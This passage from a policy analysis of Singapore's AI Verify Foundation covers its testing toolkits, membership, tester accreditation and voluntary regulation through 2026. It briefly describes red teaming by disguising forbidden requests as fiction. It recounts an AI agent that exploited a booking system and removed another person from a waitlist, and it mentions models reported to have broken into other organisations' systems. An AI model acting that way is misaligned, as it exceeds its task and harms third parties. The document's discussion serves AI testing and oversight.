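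Teo released the code so that outside experts would produce new and better tests. By early 2024, the main AI Verify repository on GitHub had 14 active contributors, not counting two automated accounts, and they changed the code infrequently. Some of the 14 may have worked for IMDA, which would make the number of outside contributors smaller.

The toolkit's limits probably discouraged both contributors and users at that time:

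- It supported established software libraries for tabular data, such as scikit-learn and XGBoost, but not language tasks or time series.
- It had gained a way to query a model through an API (a connection between programs), but the instructions covered only how to set up the connection.
- Its documentation addressed programmers, governance specialists and risk managers all at once, with no separate steps for each group.
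- It had few worked examples, so a risk manager could not easily see what a finished test would look like.

IMDA staff seem to have been maintaining the toolkit two years after the launch. According to Exceeds AI, a service that automatically summarises programmers' work, an account with "imda" in its name fixed security weaknesses in the repository in July 2025, updated the deployment software and extended the checks on the toolkit's own code. One account is weak evidence, and there seems to be no published breakdown of how much code comes from outside IMDA.

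Figures for Project Moonshot, the Foundation's later toolkit for language models, are also modest. Good First Issue's *aiverify-foundation/moonshot*, a listing for people who want to contribute to open-source projects, shows 293 stars (users' bookmarks) and 57 forks (copies that users can change). The latest code change it lists is from 11 December 2025, so programmers were still working on Moonshot about 18 months after its release.

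Depscope's *aiverify-moonshot*, an undated entry on a site that rates software packages, shows 25 versions but only 26 downloads a week. That does not suggest wide use, though downloads are a rough measure because automated systems inflate them and one download can serve a whole company.

### More members, but few accounts of use

The Foundation's membership has clearly grown several times over since the launch, when it had roughly 50 to 60 members. Its website now has about 50 statements from general members whose names begin with A or B alone, though some of these organisations may have left since.

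More than a third of those 50 or so sell AI testing, security or governance. Among them, Advai specialises in AI assurance, Armilla assesses AI systems for risk, and Bureau Veritas is a long-established testing company. AgenticAssure.ai and Aivance joined to work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. These firms have expertise the Foundation needs, and they gain customers if testing becomes normal practice. Their presence shows there is a market for AI assurance, but not that banks, hospitals or employers use AI Verify.

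Published accounts from users are scarce. In early 2024, the AI Verify website had three, from IBM, Singapore Airlines and the recruitment platform X0PA. All were brief and gave little detail on how each company had set up its tests or used the results. One company had difficulty testing a human resources chatbot during the pilot because the toolkit did not support that type of model.

Showing that products have changed would take more evidence than this. An employer might report, for example, that a test had revealed a gap between men and women in its hiring model, and that the gap had narrowed after it retrained the model. Companies may have had such results and kept them private, since AI Verify lets them decide who sees a report. But without published cases, membership and download numbers cannot show that AI has become safer or fairer.

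### Joint work on generative AI

The Foundation's main activity soon moved to generative AI, which the original toolkit could not test. On 31 October 2023, the Foundation and IMDA announced the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, a programme to bring together model developers, companies that build applications on those models, and outside testers. They released a draft catalogue of ways to evaluate large language models alongside it. The catalogue gave participants a common reference but contained no findings on how safe particular products were.

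Project Moonshot put some of those methods into software. IMDA released it as an open beta, a public trial version, on 31 May 2024, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024). It combines two kinds of test:

- Benchmarking puts a fixed set of prompts to a model and scores the answers, so that a company can compare models or versions.
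- Red teaming means trying to provoke harmful or incorrect answers, for example by disguising a forbidden request as fiction.

Moonshot is the clearest case of a company helping to build a tool. Ong Chen Hui, as chair of the Governing Committee, said in a release from the software company DataRobot that Moonshot would not have been possible without partners such as DataRobot. The release does not specify how much of the work DataRobot did. A DataRobot director praises Moonshot on the AI Verify Foundation's website, which still describes the toolkit as a beta.

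IMDA has since tied Moonshot to its testing guidance. In 2025, it consulted the public for four weeks on a draft "starter kit" for testing applications based on language models. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* explains that developers would gradually get the matching tests through Moonshot. Moonshot's download figures may therefore understate its importance, because companies can follow the guidance with other software.

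The Foundation also worked with MLCommons on AILuminate, a safety benchmark that MLCommons released in December 2024. It measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers to prompts in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime and self-harm. No model in the first results earned the top grade. The Foundation and MLCommons later produced a trial version in Chinese. AILuminate was an international effort with many contributors, so the Foundation can take at most part of the credit.

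### Testing real applications

The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the Foundation and IMDA launched in February 2025, came closest to what Teo had promised. IMDA paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations using generative AI in real applications. Testing an application differs from testing its underlying model. A bank's chatbot might run on a model with excellent benchmark scores and still give a customer the wrong interest rate because it retrieved an old document.

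The pilot's report drew four practical lessons:

1. Companies should first work out which risks matter for their own application.
2. They should not expect to find suitable test data, and will usually have to create some.
3. They should check the steps inside an application as well as its final answers. In the bank example, this would reveal the old document.
4. They can use one language model to grade another's answers, which is much faster than human grading, but people need to check the grades.

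These lessons concern how to test and don't show whether the 17 applications were safe. They still filled a gap in the 2023 toolkit, whose tests needed a known correct answer. The Foundation and IMDA then turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which the Foundation says connects companies with testers and helps the testers refine their methods.

IMDA drew on the sandbox for its next piece of guidance, a starter kit for testing AI agents. Its chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced the kit on 14 October 2026. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the telecoms company Singtel. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models for safety risks, also took part.

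The kit has four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Its main advance is to examine what an agent did while carrying out its task. Ng gave the example of an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user had a booking could have passed this agent, but its activity log would have shown the removal.

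### Accredited testers

In 2023, customers had no easy way to tell whether an outside assessor was competent. The Foundation's AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which Teo announced on 18 May 2026, addresses this. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that Teo's aim was to set standards and maintain confidence in the testers themselves.

Ng named the first five accredited firms in October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had shown early interest, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. Asenion, a general member, had also shown early interest but was not in the first group.

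The Foundation evaluates a firm's technical competence, operations and finances. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that accreditation lasts one year and covers specific kinds of testing, so a firm accredited to test chatbots may not be accredited to test other systems. Accreditation concerns the firm's competence as a tester and does not mean that the government has approved the products it tests.

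The programme also creates a possible conflict of interest, because Resaro has a vote on the Governing Committee of the Foundation that decides whether to accredit Resaro and its competitors. There is no evidence that Resaro's membership affected the decision, and a firm that specialises in AI testing is an obvious candidate. But the committee's confidentiality makes it harder for a rejected competitor to check whether membership played a part. The Foundation could reduce the concern by publishing who makes accreditation decisions and when members must withdraw from them.

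### Reach in other countries

Singapore has had more success linking AI Verify to voluntary standards abroad than to foreign law. In October 2023, IMDA and the US standards institute NIST completed a mapping between AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The mapping, also called a crosswalk, matches each item in one framework with the related items in the other. A company that has documented human oversight for AI Verify can look up where the same evidence fits in NIST's framework instead of starting again.

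The Foundation later published a similar mapping to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how organisations manage AI. These mappings reduce paperwork for companies that operate in several countries, and the Future of Privacy Forum had said AI Verify would need to fit with foreign regulation to succeed. But NIST's framework is itself voluntary, and a mapping does not oblige a regulator to accept a test result. No foreign regulator appears to treat an AI Verify report as proof of compliance with its rules.

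In 2026, Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. It would let different testers reproduce and compare results. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* states that the proposal builds on AI Verify, the starter kit for language-model applications and the assurance sandbox. If other countries adopt the standard, this could become the Foundation's widest influence, because laws and contracts often refer to ISO standards. The draft could change a great deal before then.

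Singapore will chair ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, in 2027. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, says in AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) that Singapore intends to promote common testing tools for AI agents in the region.

### Still voluntary in late 2026

The government has added guidance every year without making AI Verify compulsory. Members of parliament repeatedly asked in 2026 whether this would change. In February, Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would require content filters and watermarks for high-risk tools, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok. MDDI (2026), the successor to the ministry MCI, replied that testing standards and technical solutions were "still developing", much the same reason MCI had given in 2023.

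In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger a change from voluntary guidance on AI agents to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied that uses and safeguards were still evolving and that it would adjust the guidance as necessary, but named no trigger.

The fullest statement of the government's position came on 7 July, in a reply to Alex Yeo. According to MDDI (2026), the need for regulation depends on how people deploy a system, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. The ministry gave several examples of laws that already apply:

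- The Workplace Fairness Act, which was not yet in force, will cover employers that use AI to make employment decisions.
- The Online Criminal Harms Act lets the police disrupt scams that use AI.
- An amendment to election law targets digitally generated or manipulated content about candidates.

These laws deal with harm, and none of the ministry's examples requires a test beforehand. An employer whose hiring model discriminates could therefore break the law even with a complete AI Verify report, and not testing a model would not by itself break the law.

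Guidelines in finance and healthcare add more specific expectations. The ministry noted that such guidelines may not require compliance at first, but give regulators feedback for later policy. In August, Cai asked about mandatory requirements for high-consequence uses of AI agents, and MDDI (2026) referred back to the July answer.

In a Reuters interview on 20 May 2026, Teo said Singapore was discussing "nutrition labels" with technology companies (Malay Mail, 2026). The labels would show the right and wrong ways to use consumer products with AI features. She said the government might start with a voluntary framework and see how effective the labels were before taking "the next step".

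Two months later, IMDA issued voluntary transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots. They recommend a plain-language "info card" covering what a chatbot can and cannot do, how the provider tests and protects it, how it uses data, and where users can report concerns. IMDA and Aicadium had suggested something similar in their June 2023 discussion paper.

Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, the banks DBS and OCBC, Singapore Airlines and the health technology agency Synapxe said they intended to use the guidelines as a reference over the following 12 months. Google, Meta, DBS and Singapore Airlines were early members of the Foundation. Using the guidelines "as a reference" is a weak commitment, because a company could do so without publishing a card. MDDI has called the guidelines a "voluntary baseline".

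Teo's public statements then moved towards stronger safeguards. In September, after several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," Teo wrote (Lee, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, 2026). On 6 October, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was studying further measures. Neither statement came with a draft law or a date.

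Accreditation makes compulsory testing more practical than it was in 2023. Lee Wan Sie had argued that a regulator must know how to enforce a rule before making it. Singapore now has published testing methods and five firms whose competence the Foundation has checked, so it could require outside tests for a few high-risk uses. Five firms would probably be too few for an economy-wide requirement. Ng encouraged other experienced testers to apply.

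### What membership contributed

The joint projects needed companies to take part, but it is less clear that those companies needed to be members of the Foundation. The assurance pilot needed organisations willing to open their applications to testers, and IMDA could not have supplied those applications itself. The growing number of testing firms in the Foundation probably made it easier to find 16 for the pilot. DataRobot also helped with Moonshot, though the size of its contribution is unknown.

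Much of this cooperation could have happened without a membership scheme. Google and Microsoft gave IMDA feedback on AI Verify in 2022, before the Foundation existed. Anyone could comment by email on the draft starter kit for language models. For the kit on agents, IMDA consulted companies that deploy and test AI, and they did not need a vote on the Governing Committee to take part. Premier members may have shaped the Foundation's priorities through the committee, but the committee has published no decisions that would show this.

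IMDA's contribution is easier to identify. It built the original toolkit and ran the sandbox and the pilot with the Foundation, and one of its officials chaired the Governing Committee when Moonshot came out. The NIST mapping was an agreement between two government bodies. The government sets Singapore's regulatory policy and decided to keep testing voluntary.

There seems to be no public account of how much IMDA and the members have each spent on the Foundation's work, in money or staff time. If IMDA pays for most of this work, the projects would depend on continued government funding, however many companies join.
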